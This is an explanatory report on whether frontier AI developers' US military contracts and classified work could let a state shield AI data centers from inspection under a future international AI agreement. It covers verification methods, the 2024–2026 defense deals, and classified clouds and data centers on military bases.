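# Defense contracts of frontier AI developers as grounds for shielding facilities from inspection

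## What is a national security exemption from inspection?

A national security exemption is a rule that lets a state keep international inspectors away from a facility or activity on security grounds. Many arms control agreements rely on inspections so that each party can verify that the others comply. A state that refuses inspection normally invites suspicion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) notes that in nuclear non-proliferation, other states may presume that an uncooperative party is hiding a violation. An exemption makes that presumption much harder to justify because it makes the refusal lawful.

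No treaty limits AI development today, so no state has had reason to claim a national security exemption for an AI data center. Since 2024, several frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) have taken on work for the US military, some of it secret. If governments one day signed a treaty that limited AI development and let the parties check compliance, a state could cite this military work as a reason to keep inspectors out of places where the same companies train commercial models.

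### What inspectors would look for

Training creates or changes a model, while inference runs a finished model to answer requests. Many proposals for an AI agreement would limit large training runs, which need many specialized chips. Baker and colleagues count AI development as large-scale if it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Frontier projects were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

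Data centers are the natural place to inspect because frontier AI training needs so much hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check. Frontier training requires it, inspectors can measure it, and only a few companies own enough of it to train frontier models. It also depends on physical equipment housed in large buildings, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

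In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose that inspectors, once inside, match the identifiers on chips against an inventory, read the chips' activity logs, review the records of large training runs and look for signs of tampering. At the developer's offices, they would review code and interview key staff. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a cruder method that could start immediately, in which inspectors count the chips and then install cameras to make sure none leave.

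An exemption could do so much damage because inspectors check a site by accounting for its chips' working time. A data center with N chips can supply N × T chip-hours of work over T hours. Inspectors subtract the chip-hours that they can tie to permitted work, and the site passes if the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run. All the chip-hours from a closed room stay in the remainder because inspectors can't tie them to permitted work. At a hypothetical site with 100,000 chips, a tenth of them exempt, inspectors could account for every hour of the other 90,000 and still not know how the exempt 10,000 were used. Over 90 days, those 10,000 chips can supply 21.6 million chip-hours, which is enough for large-scale development by the definition that Baker and colleagues use.

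Inspecting large data centers would not catch every violation. Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to be concentrated in a few large facilities as long as nobody restricts them, but under a ban a cheating state would probably spread the work over many smaller sites. States would also continue to monitor facilities from outside with satellites, energy data and informants, and an exemption from inspection would not affect those methods. Wasil and colleagues consider them good at finding large facilities but weak at detecting violations in software. Outside monitoring is therefore a poor way to learn what the chips in a known facility are doing.

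### Declarations, inspections and managed access

Much of the vocabulary of national security exemptions comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections of military and industrial sites.

A *declaration* is a state's formal report of what it has and where. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declare weapons facilities and plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts (*Fundamental Provisions*, National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, India). For AI, Krawec (2026) outlines a confidential inventory of a data center's hardware, from chips to cooling systems, in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, but rates its feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand one.

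A *routine inspection* is a scheduled visit to a facility that the state has declared. Inspectors compare what they find there with what the state reported.

A *challenge inspection* is a short-notice visit to a site where another party to a treaty suspects a violation, made at that party's request. The Chemical Weapons Convention's article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any party request one anywhere on another party's territory, and the inspected state must permit it. Notice can be as short as 12 hours.

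*Managed access* is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* lets the host state remove papers, shroud equipment, log off computers or limit inspectors to a sample of buildings they choose. The state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it withholds is unrelated to the suspected violation.

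These measures would need rethinking for AI. Covering the computers in a chemical plant hides little that an inspector needs to see, but covering those in a data center would hide what the inspector came to examine. The convention also allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their access to the site. Scrubbing a chemical plant in that time is hard, but an operator can stop a training run in moments, leaving inspectors to rely on logs and records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests visiting only the largest clusters and opening randomly chosen racks, only to check whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment.

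### Classified information and classified rooms

The US government sorts its secrets into three levels, confidential, secret and top secret, by how much harm their disclosure would do. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) has a separate scale for computer networks. Impact Level 6 covers information up to the secret level, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term, refers to more sensitive systems.

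A *facility clearance* is the government's finding that a company site is eligible for access to classified information. It does not make everything on the premises secret.

A *classified enclave* is a physically and electronically separate part of a site that the government has approved for classified work. It might be a locked room with its own network, in a building otherwise used for commercial work. An exemption could cover only that room or the whole property, and the broader exemption could shield tens of thousands more chips from inspection.

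### From a defense contract to a closed gate

Four steps lead from a contract to a blocked inspection:

1. A developer signs a defense contract.
2. Some of its work becomes classified.
3. The state claims an exemption for the place where that work happens.
4. The state refuses inspectors entry to a site that also trains commercial models.

Frontier AI developers already hold defense contracts and do classified work. In July 2025 the Pentagon picked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In May 2026 the War Department's release *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies whose AI would run on classified networks, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI that February. Some of the eight were still settling details. By September the use of frontier models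 on such networks was routine enough that the Pentagon was switching suppliers. After a dispute over contract terms, it had moved about 90 percent of its classified work from Anthropic's models to competitors' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The claim of exemption and the refusal of entry are hypothetical, since there is no AI agreement and there are no inspectors. They also do not follow automatically from the contracts. The May 2026 agreements concern deployment on the Pentagon's own networks, and a model can run there without any military secrets entering the building where the company trained it. The argument for closing a commercial training site to inspectors is much stronger if classified work happens there.

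### Who can claim the exemption

A company cannot invoke a treaty exemption by itself, because only its state is a party to the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the right to protect sensitive installations belongs to the inspected state, even when the installation is a private factory.

The US follows the same pattern for nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, may inspect certain American sites, subject to what US law calls a national security exclusion. The Defense Department's *Application of the National Security Exclusion* (2019), an internal instruction, defines this as a unilateral right of US government agencies with security interests at stake. Contractors have a smaller role under a defense procurement rule titled *National security exclusion*. A contractor that must report an activity under the US agreement with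 the IAEA notifies the Defense Department official who manages its program. That official either determines whether and how inspectors could have access or writes a justification for keeping them out.

Companies can still lobby their governments to resist inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts how the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for fear of losing trade secrets. A frontier developer that wanted to keep inspectors out could likewise press its government to claim an exemption, and a defense contract would give it a better argument than trade secrets alone. But the government would have to agree, and it would have to justify the claim to the other parties.

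### Why some secrecy is legitimate

States have good reasons to want exemptions from inspection, although it would be simpler to have none. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that states fear rivals will exploit weaknesses in their military and industrial systems, while companies fear losing the insights that keep them ahead. An AI site holds plenty that is worth stealing, including the trained model, the algorithms behind it and its users' data. A classified enclave might also hold intelligence reports or reveal what the armed forces use AI for. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a facility's location or computing capacity could give away other strategic information.

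Human inspectors make this worse because they remember what they see. Harack prefers software that checks a rule and reports only the result, which both sides can confirm by reading the code beforehand. Some of the necessary technology is already on the market, in chips that can run an agreed program on private data without exposing the data. Harack considers it probably good enough for commercial models, but its designers did not build it to protect state secrets against a determined attack by the United States or China. Until more secure technology exists, a government can reasonably refuse to trust its most sensitive work to these tools.

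States are also unlikely to sign a treaty that leaves their secrets unprotected. Baker and colleagues observe that avoiding dangerous leaks has historically been crucial to the politics of verification. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban large-scale training, would adjust its monitoring to how sensitive a site is for national security. Any agreement that states would accept will therefore probably include some form of exemption or restricted access, and the harder problem is limiting it.

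### Three kinds of claim

Imagine a campus with one classified room and ten halls of chips that train commercial models.

In a *sincere claim of the right breadth*, the state bars inspectors from the room but lets them into the halls. It also offers other evidence, perhaps a measurement of the room's power supply, that the room is too small for a forbidden training run.

In a *sincere claim that is too broad*, the state closes the whole campus to inspectors. Officials may worry about what inspectors could learn near the secret room, or they may not have had time to find out which halls are harmless. The Pentagon's nuclear instruction shows how ordinary caution leads to this result. If essential information about a facility is missing, the exclusion applies until the information arrives. The exclusion can also cover a facility that might give inspectors access to a military site because it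 is close to that site or associated with it. Officials are supposed to try managed access first, but they exclude inspectors if they are still in doubt.

A *strategic designation* is a security label that a state creates or widens to avoid inspection, with no real secret to justify it. The state might move a token military project into one of the ten halls, or redraw the boundary of the classified room to include the main training cluster. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits this kind of abuse. A state may protect its national security during a challenge inspection, but may not use that right to conceal a violation.

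A state may claim too broad an exemption in good faith or as a way to avoid inspection. Inspectors may be unable to tell which, and both kinds of claim leave the same number of chips unchecked. Motive is very hard to prove, but breadth is easier to argue about because inspectors can ask which rooms hold the secret and what other evidence the state will offer for the rest. A limit on breadth would restrain both kinds of claim without requiring anyone to prove bad faith.

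## What defense work have AI developers taken on since 2024?

At the beginning of 2024, OpenAI prohibited military use of its models, and Google had pledged to keep its AI out of weapons. By May 2026, both had agreed to put their models on the military's classified networks.

### 2024: Looser rules and new partners

OpenAI explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses in its terms of service until 2024, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). That January it deleted the phrase but kept a rule against using its services to develop weapons. In December it announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of military drones and other weapons, to improve defenses against enemy drones. The companies published no contract value, but they said OpenAI's models would help operators interpret sensor data and that they planned to train the models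 on Anduril's records of drone threats.

Anthropic reached classified systems before its rivals did, by working through other companies. In November 2024, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, announced that US defense and intelligence agencies would be able to use Anthropic's Claude models inside Palantir's software. The software ran on Amazon's cloud, in an environment that the Pentagon had approved for information up to the secret level. According to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Anthropic's collaboration with the CIA dates to at least late 2023.

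Meta has worked less directly with the military. Also in November 2024, it announced that US agencies and contractors working on national security could use Llama, its family of downloadable models, although the license otherwise prohibited military use. Its partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. A contractor can download Llama, adapt it and run it on its own machines, so Meta does not have to host the model or know what the contractor does with it. Meta received none of the Pentagon's frontier AI awards in 2025 and is not on the list of companies that agreed in May 2026 to put AI on classified networks. Its most direct military project is a plan, announced with Anduril in May 2025, to develop headsets for soldiers.

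### 2025: Four awards of up to $200 million

In February 2025 Google dropped its own restrictions, which The Intercept describes as a ban on using Google's AI for surveillance or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people.

That summer the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) hired four frontier developers directly. OpenAI received its award in June, and Anthropic, Google and xAI received theirs in July. CDAO (2025) announced a ceiling of $200 million for each company. The developers would build AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, for combat, intelligence and office work.

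The Pentagon had committed far less than the ceiling, which is the most the government may spend. It set aside $1,999,998 for each of the July awards at signing, about 1 percent of the ceiling, according to the War Department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). (The notice names the third July recipient as AIQ Phase LLC, evidently xAI's contracting entity.) OpenAI's total was still about $2.0 million in March 2026, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts, although the Pentagon had by then extended the agreement to June 2027.

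OpenAI's largest publicly recorded payment came from a little-noticed October 2025 contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, for a year of "AI platform training" at $3.5 million. Poulson attributes the lack of attention partly to the type of contract. The Pentagon made all of these awards as *other transaction agreements*, which fall outside the ordinary federal procurement rules and do not appear on USASpending.gov, a public website that tracks federal spending. Another public database did list them, but in early 2026 the government began redirecting its users to a site that requires a login. A foreign government might therefore struggle to check whether a developer held the contract behind a claimed exemption.

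OpenAI and the Pentagon also described the same work differently. OpenAI said its June contract would help with health care for service members, analysis of acquisition data and cyber defense, all subject to its usage policies. In its award notice, the Pentagon said the purpose was to address "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains." Both descriptions can be accurate, since "enterprise" covers administration. A government that wanted to justify exempting a facility from inspection would naturally quote its own description rather than the developer's.

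Some of the early results were ordinary office tools. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work that started with Google's Gemini models. The Pentagon says more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used it within five months. At that stage Anthropic was the only one of the platform's original partners whose models were also used in classified work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

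### 2026: The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

Anthropic lost that position within months. In early January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation that used Claude through Palantir. An Anthropic executive then contacted Palantir to ask whether the military had used the model, a senior official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

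Anthropic called the inquiry routine, but Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, took it as a threat. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), he recalled worrying that the software might refuse a request during the next such operation and put troops at risk. He took the matter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth because the military had no alternative supplier ready.

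The Pentagon wanted developers to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic refused to sign on those terms and asked for exceptions covering certain surveillance and autonomous weapons, as Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reported. Digital Journal's *US court refuses to overturn Pentagon ban on Anthropic* (2026) gives the two uses that the company would not permit:

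- fully autonomous lethal weapons
- mass domestic surveillance of Americans

Anthropic was not trying to leave military work altogether. A court released emails between Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Constantin (2026) concludes from them in *Anthropic* that the two men were fighting over limits on how the military could use the models, not over its access to them.

The disagreement was about whether existing law set sufficient limits. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to block something the law allows. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) gives the opposing argument that lawmakers wrote the surveillance rules without AI in mind. The Pentagon can already collect large amounts of information about people, from social media posts to gun permits, and AI makes it much easier to use that information against civilians. Senator Elizabeth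 Warren (2026) similarly wrote in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. On both subjects, a promise to stay within the law would have left the military free to do most of what Anthropic wanted to rule out.

Talks collapsed on February 27. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump ordered all federal departments to stop using Anthropic's AI, and that by the next day the Pentagon had cancelled the company's $200 million contract. Hegseth declared Anthropic a *supply chain risk*, a label the government typically reserves for foreign adversaries. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to C4ISRNet's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

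### OpenAI and xAI step in

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on the day Anthropic's talks failed. Earlier that week, xAI had agreed to put its Grok models on classified systems.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal reflected two company principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require human responsibility for the use of force. The terms OpenAI published were weaker on weapons than what Anthropic had asked for, although the two principles sound close to it. They barred the military from using OpenAI's technology to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The government can change its own policy, which would also change the restriction.

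Altman called the deal "definitely rushed." Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that after a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed in early March to add protections against domestic surveillance. Some former officials remained doubtful. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he had no confidence in the published language and did not believe parts of it. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

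The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase Claude out of classified networks, Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported in March. That month, despite the ban, US Central Command was using Claude in its bombing campaign against Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Intercept cites.

By September 10, only about a tenth of the classified work was left to move, and Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. He told Vincent and other reporters that the Pentagon had replaced Claude months earlier in Maven, the Palantir system the military uses to sort and analyze intelligence. By then, Maven's users were working with models from OpenAI and xAI. On October 6, 정 (2026) reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, citing the BBC, that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had planned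 to finish by the end of August but ran late because so many systems contained Claude.

### The agreements of May 1

The Pentagon had meanwhile widened its choice of suppliers. On May 1, 2026, it announced seven agreements for classified networks, and Breaking Defense reported that it added an eighth, with Oracle, a few hours later. All eight agreements cover work on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are for secret and more sensitive information.

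Of these companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX train frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run large cloud services, and Nvidia designs the chips that much of the industry depends on. Reflection is a startup that had not yet released a model when Warren wrote to Hegseth in July. Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon wanted a mix of open models, proprietary models and infrastructure so that it would never again rely on one partner.

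Cloud companies may matter as much to inspectors as the developers do. A company that rents out data centers could host both classified government work and commercial training for several developers. If its defense agreement became a reason to close a whole site to inspectors, the exemption would also cover customers with no part in the military work.

The announcement left out most of what an outsider would need to judge such a claim, including prices and the contract text. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies already had permission to operate on classified networks, and Pentagon spokespeople did not answer its questions. Warren complained that Congress knew little more than the public. According to her letter, the Pentagon had disclosed nothing about the contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. Among other things, she requested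 the full text and asked whether every company had the same terms.

### What the released contracts contain

Most of what the public knows about the contract terms comes from a lawsuit The Intercept filed under the Freedom of Information Act, a US law that lets people request government records. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents and, in September 2026, published its findings on the 2025 awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and on later amendments.

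The four developers had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from combat and automated decision-making to logistics. They had also agreed to act as advisers, with their staff running seminars, taking part in simulated crises and forecasting the risks that their next models might create. Google was to brief the Pentagon, sometimes in classified settings, on how adversaries use AI.

The contracts also allow the Pentagon to give the companies test data drawn from military uses, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on missions and threats. This bears more directly on inspection, because a developer's offices could hold sensitive military information even if its models run elsewhere. A state could reasonably ask for limits on what inspectors see in those offices. It would have a weaker argument for closing a data center to inspectors, since briefing a company's engineers on military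 threats does not make its chips secret.

One passage in all four contracts bears more directly on the chips. The Pentagon hoped that this exchange would permit "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Refinement could mean further training on military material, or it could mean that a developer uses feedback from its military users to improve the next commercial version. Only further training on sensitive data would give a state much reason to protect the hardware involved.

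OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026 also covers staff. The company will place engineers with the military to help government employees set up and use its system. These engineers may work with combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations around the world. Such postings give OpenAI's staff access to military secrets without bringing those secrets into the company's data centers.

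The papers also led to a dispute over what OpenAI had signed. They include an updated contract that requests a model with "minimal refusal rates," or one that seldom declines a military user's request. OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the language and that the final agreement omits it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had asked only for final contracts and that no document it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard that confirmation. If the Pentagon's own lawyer could not immediately tell which contract was in force, foreign inspectors would have little hope of telling from the papers alone.

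Much of the material remains secret. The government redacted the descriptions of deliverables it added as the project grew, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also redacted an entire section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment. The Intercept found no such section in the documents for Google and xAI, but this is weak evidence that those companies accepted less oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks. It also reported no clause that sets aside rooms or chips at a developer's own site, though the redacted text could contain one.

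### Ties that a state could cite, and withdraw

Nearly every leading US AI developer now has a defense tie that the government could cite to shield the developer's facilities from inspection, though some ties would support a much stronger argument than others.

| Developer | Main defense ties | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prototype award, June 2025; Cyber Command contract, October 2025; classified network agreement, February 2026 | Supplier for classified networks |
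| Google | Prototype award, July 2025; classified network agreement, May 2026 | Supplier for classified networks |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Prototype award, July 2025; classified systems agreement, February 2026 | Supplier for classified networks |
| Anthropic | Claude on classified systems through Palantir and Amazon, from 2024; prototype award, July 2025 | Award cancelled; Pentagon reported to have stopped using its products |
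| Meta | Llama open to defense users, from November 2024; headsets with Anduril, from May 2025 | Not among the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements |

An exemption for any company with a defense contract would therefore shield most American frontier developers from inspection, whether their contracts were for secret intelligence work or for training staff to use a chatbot. Contract size would not separate strong claims from weak ones, since the Pentagon initially committed only about $2 million to each of the prototype awards.

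Anthropic's case shows how quickly the government can end such a relationship. If an AI agreement had existed in 2025, the United States might have exempted one of Anthropic's training sites from inspection because of the company's classified work. The reason for the exemption would have disappeared in 2026, while the chips and commercial training stayed at the site. Inspectors could then have asked to enter, but they could have accounted for the months of unchecked computing only with good records from the exempt period.

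The government can create defense ties with a developer as quickly as it can end them. The Pentagon amended OpenAI's existing prototype contract to cover classified networks on the same day it broke with Anthropic. A state that expected an inspection could give a commercial developer classified work at short notice in the same way.

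## Where is the classified work done?

Two developers with identical defense contracts could have very different claims to an exemption from inspection. A state would have good reason to restrict inspectors' access to a developer's main training cluster if classified work was done there. But a developer that only sent the military a copy of its model might have no classified information in its own buildings.

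The Pentagon runs finished models in classified clouds, and it plans to let developers train copies of their models on classified data. It is also offering companies land on military bases for commercial data centers.

### Running a finished model in a classified cloud

A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called *weights*. The developer can copy that file to other computers and run the model there. For classified work, the copy goes to computers that the Pentagon has approved to hold secrets.

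The Pentagon grants this approval to the hosting environment. DefenseScoop explains that the Impact Levels set which kinds of data a cloud service may hold. Level 5 is the highest level for unclassified data, so classified work needs Level 6 or 7. Approval at those levels applies to particular servers and services and does not make the developer's training cluster classified.

Much of the military's use of these models needs no such approval. In August 2026 ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's office platform (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three had clearance for Level 5. According to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026), the platform had 1.7 million users by then, and the military version of ChatGPT keeps its data within its own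 environment and does not use it for training. A Pentagon official told Federal News Network that the platform would eventually extend to Levels 6 and 7. Until it does, GenAI.mil gives a state no classified information to protect, however heavily the military uses it.

Classified work may run on hardware that the developer does not operate. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, notes that Palantir and Amazon, not Anthropic, operated the systems that hosted Claude.

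German also describes how such a system can use secret documents without teaching them to the model:

1. An analyst types a question.
2. The software searches a secure library that holds only documents the analyst has clearance to read.
3. It passes the relevant passages to a commercial model running on secure servers.
4. The model uses the passages to write an answer.
5. The system often deletes the question and answer when the session ends.

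None of this changes the weights. The documents stay in the library, and the system does not need to send anything back to the developer. This work therefore puts no classified data at the site where the developer trained the model, although the developer's offices might hold some for other reasons, such as military briefings.

The state could truthfully cite security to shield the classified enclave, including its servers, document library and any records of analysts' queries, but not the commercial training site. It would still have to show that the enclave was too small for a forbidden training run, because chips that run a model can usually train one too.

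The same limit would apply at a cloud company's data center, even if the enclave shared a building with commercial chips, though the state could more easily argue for closing the building to inspectors.

Public evidence does not show where these enclaves are or how large they are. In February 2026 Reuters could not determine how the Pentagon planned to deploy chatbots on classified networks. By September ChatGPT and Grok were in use there, but Vincent reported only that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels varied between workspaces. The eight companies in the May agreements promised to provide resources for deployment at Levels 6 and 7, but those resources could be anything from a few engineers to whole halls of servers.

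Contract values give a rough idea of the scale of the work. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the roughly $2 million that the Pentagon first committed to each of the July 2025 awards would rent about 460 chips for 90 days. The full $200 million ceiling would rent about 46,000 for the same period. A frontier training cluster is far larger than 460 chips, but 46,000 is enough for large-scale AI development. The Pentagon has not published the prices of the classified network agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether the real number is between these figures or above both.

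### Training a copy on classified data

A model trained on secret documents would be a different case. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, relying on an unnamed US defense official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarizes the report.

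Under the plan, a developer would place a copy of its model in a data center accredited for classified projects and train it further on secret material, such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and the developer's staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using any secret material, the Pentagon would test how well models performed after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

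According to The Decoder, this was the first known sign that developers of large language models might train them directly on classified data. Earlier contracts had covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

The resulting weights would also be sensitive. German notes that an outsider with the right prompts could extract the contents of confidential files from a model trained on them. Such a model could also let intelligence staff get around the rule that they see only what they need for their work. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, gives the example of an Iraq analyst who could ask for the real names of agents in Asia.

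A truthful claim could therefore cover the adapted model as well as the enclave and the training data, but not the original model, which the developer would go on selling to the public. The Pentagon would also want to keep the two models apart, because a commercial model trained on intelligence reports might reveal them to any customer. Stricter separation would weaken the Pentagon's argument for keeping inspectors out of the commercial cluster.

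This arrangement would still be harder to handle under an AI agreement than a classified cloud that only runs models, because the secret activity would be training. Adapting a model usually takes far fewer chips than creating one, but a state could describe a much larger run as adaptation. Even if inspectors accepted that they could not examine the weights or the data, they would need a trustworthy measure of how much computing the run used.

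It is unclear whether any such training has begun. In April, German still described it as something the Pentagon was reportedly discussing. The "iterative refinement" passage in the 2025 contracts is too vague to settle the question. Vincent's September report on the move away from Anthropic covered which models the military was running and did not mention training on classified data.

The Decoder's summary also does not say who would own the accredited data centers. If they were government buildings or separate cloud facilities, the developer's main site would be unaffected. If a developer set aside a hall on its own campus, the state could truthfully claim an exemption for that hall, and a dispute over the rest of the campus would be much more likely.

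### Commercial data centers on military bases

The Army's data center program brings commercial computing onto military property. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) announced the selection of two companies in March. Carlyle, an investment firm, would develop about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas. CyrusOne, a data center company jointly owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, would develop about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies would pay for, build and operate the data centers.

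The Army would receive "a key portion" of the data centers' computing capacity as rent, in place of cash, to support its "warfighting needs," a spokesperson told Truthout in *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*. The developers could sell spare capacity commercially. The Army has not publicly said how large its portion would be, and its announcement named no commercial tenants. Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site, describes the long-term aim as campuses that combine commercial computing, sensitive military data processing and their own energy supply.

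In October 2025 the Air Force invited companies to lease land at five bases for AI data centers. U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* explains that private companies would own and operate the data centers, mainly for commercial customers. The Air Force would neither require nor guarantee any military use. If an Air Force unit later wanted to buy computing there, it would negotiate a separate agreement. One of these data centers could therefore operate on a military base without doing any military work.

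Most of the projects are still at an early stage:

| Site | Developer | Lease | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | 50 years | Reports conflict on whether the Army has signed a lease; planned opening in fiscal 2027 |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | CyrusOne | 50 years | Proposed; planned opening in fiscal 2029 |
| Air Force bases: Arnold (Tennessee), Edwards (California), McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst (New Jersey), Davis-Monthan (Arizona), Robins (Georgia) | Selection was due in January 2026 | Up to 50 years | Outcome unclear |
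| Nine Army installations, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood | Open to proposals | 25 years, with possible extension | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |

Fort Bliss is the furthest along, but its legal status is uncertain. In March, according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks companies to build commercial data centers at Fort Bliss*, the Army and Carlyle had only entered exclusive negotiations. Representative Veronica Escobar's May letter to the Army (2026) shows that the parties had yet to sign a term sheet and that the Army expected to finish its environmental review by the end of the year. In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, published in December, reports, apparently relying on a Military.com reporter, that the Army has leased the land to Carlyle. The Army had told Truthout that it must complete the environmental review before signing any final lease, so either the review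 finished on its fast schedule or "leased" refers to some earlier agreement.

A Goshute tribe opposes the proposed Army data center at Dugway because it fears for the groundwater, according to KSL's *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land* reported that the Air Force was due to choose developers in January 2026. The Air Force later extended its search to three bases in Alaska. In These Times counts only two firm deals among at least a dozen military sites.

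The Army nevertheless keeps adding candidate sites. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that in a November notice the Army offered land at nine installations and ruled out proposals for data centers without power plants. Two of the nine, Blue Grass Army Depot and Pine Bluff Arsenal, hosted international inspectors when the United States destroyed chemical weapons there, so a location on a military base does not make inspection impossible.

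These sites could be very large. El Paso Electric told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the projected demand at Fort Bliss was 3 gigawatts, while Escobar's letter gives a figure of nearly 2.5. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 3 gigawatts could power 1.5 million chips. Even the Air Force's minimum of 100 megawatts could power 50,000. But Wallstreetcn, drawing on the Financial Times, puts the expected investment at about $2 billion for each Army project. Even at $20,000 per chip, that would buy less than a tenth of the chips for a 3-gigawatt site. Unless tenants bring their own hardware, the first phase at Fort Bliss will probably be much smaller than 3 gigawatts.

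At an Army site, a truthful claim could cover the rooms and equipment that process military data, but the commercial halls would be no more secret than similar halls elsewhere. At an Air Force site with no military customers, the data center would contain nothing for the claim to protect, although the state might reasonably worry about what inspectors could see of the base on their way in.

The layout could remove much of that worry. The Air Force says it will try to move the base fence so that people can reach the data center without passing through base security. Where it can't, data center workers must meet the base's security requirements. A state could use those requirements to delay or reject foreign inspectors, so the position of the fence might matter more to inspectors than who owns the land.

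The proposed site at Fort Bliss lies next to the fence and to residential neighborhoods. Army representatives told Escobar that locations deeper inside the base could interfere with training and testing. That explanation would make it awkward to argue later that inspectors at the data center would be too close to sensitive activity.

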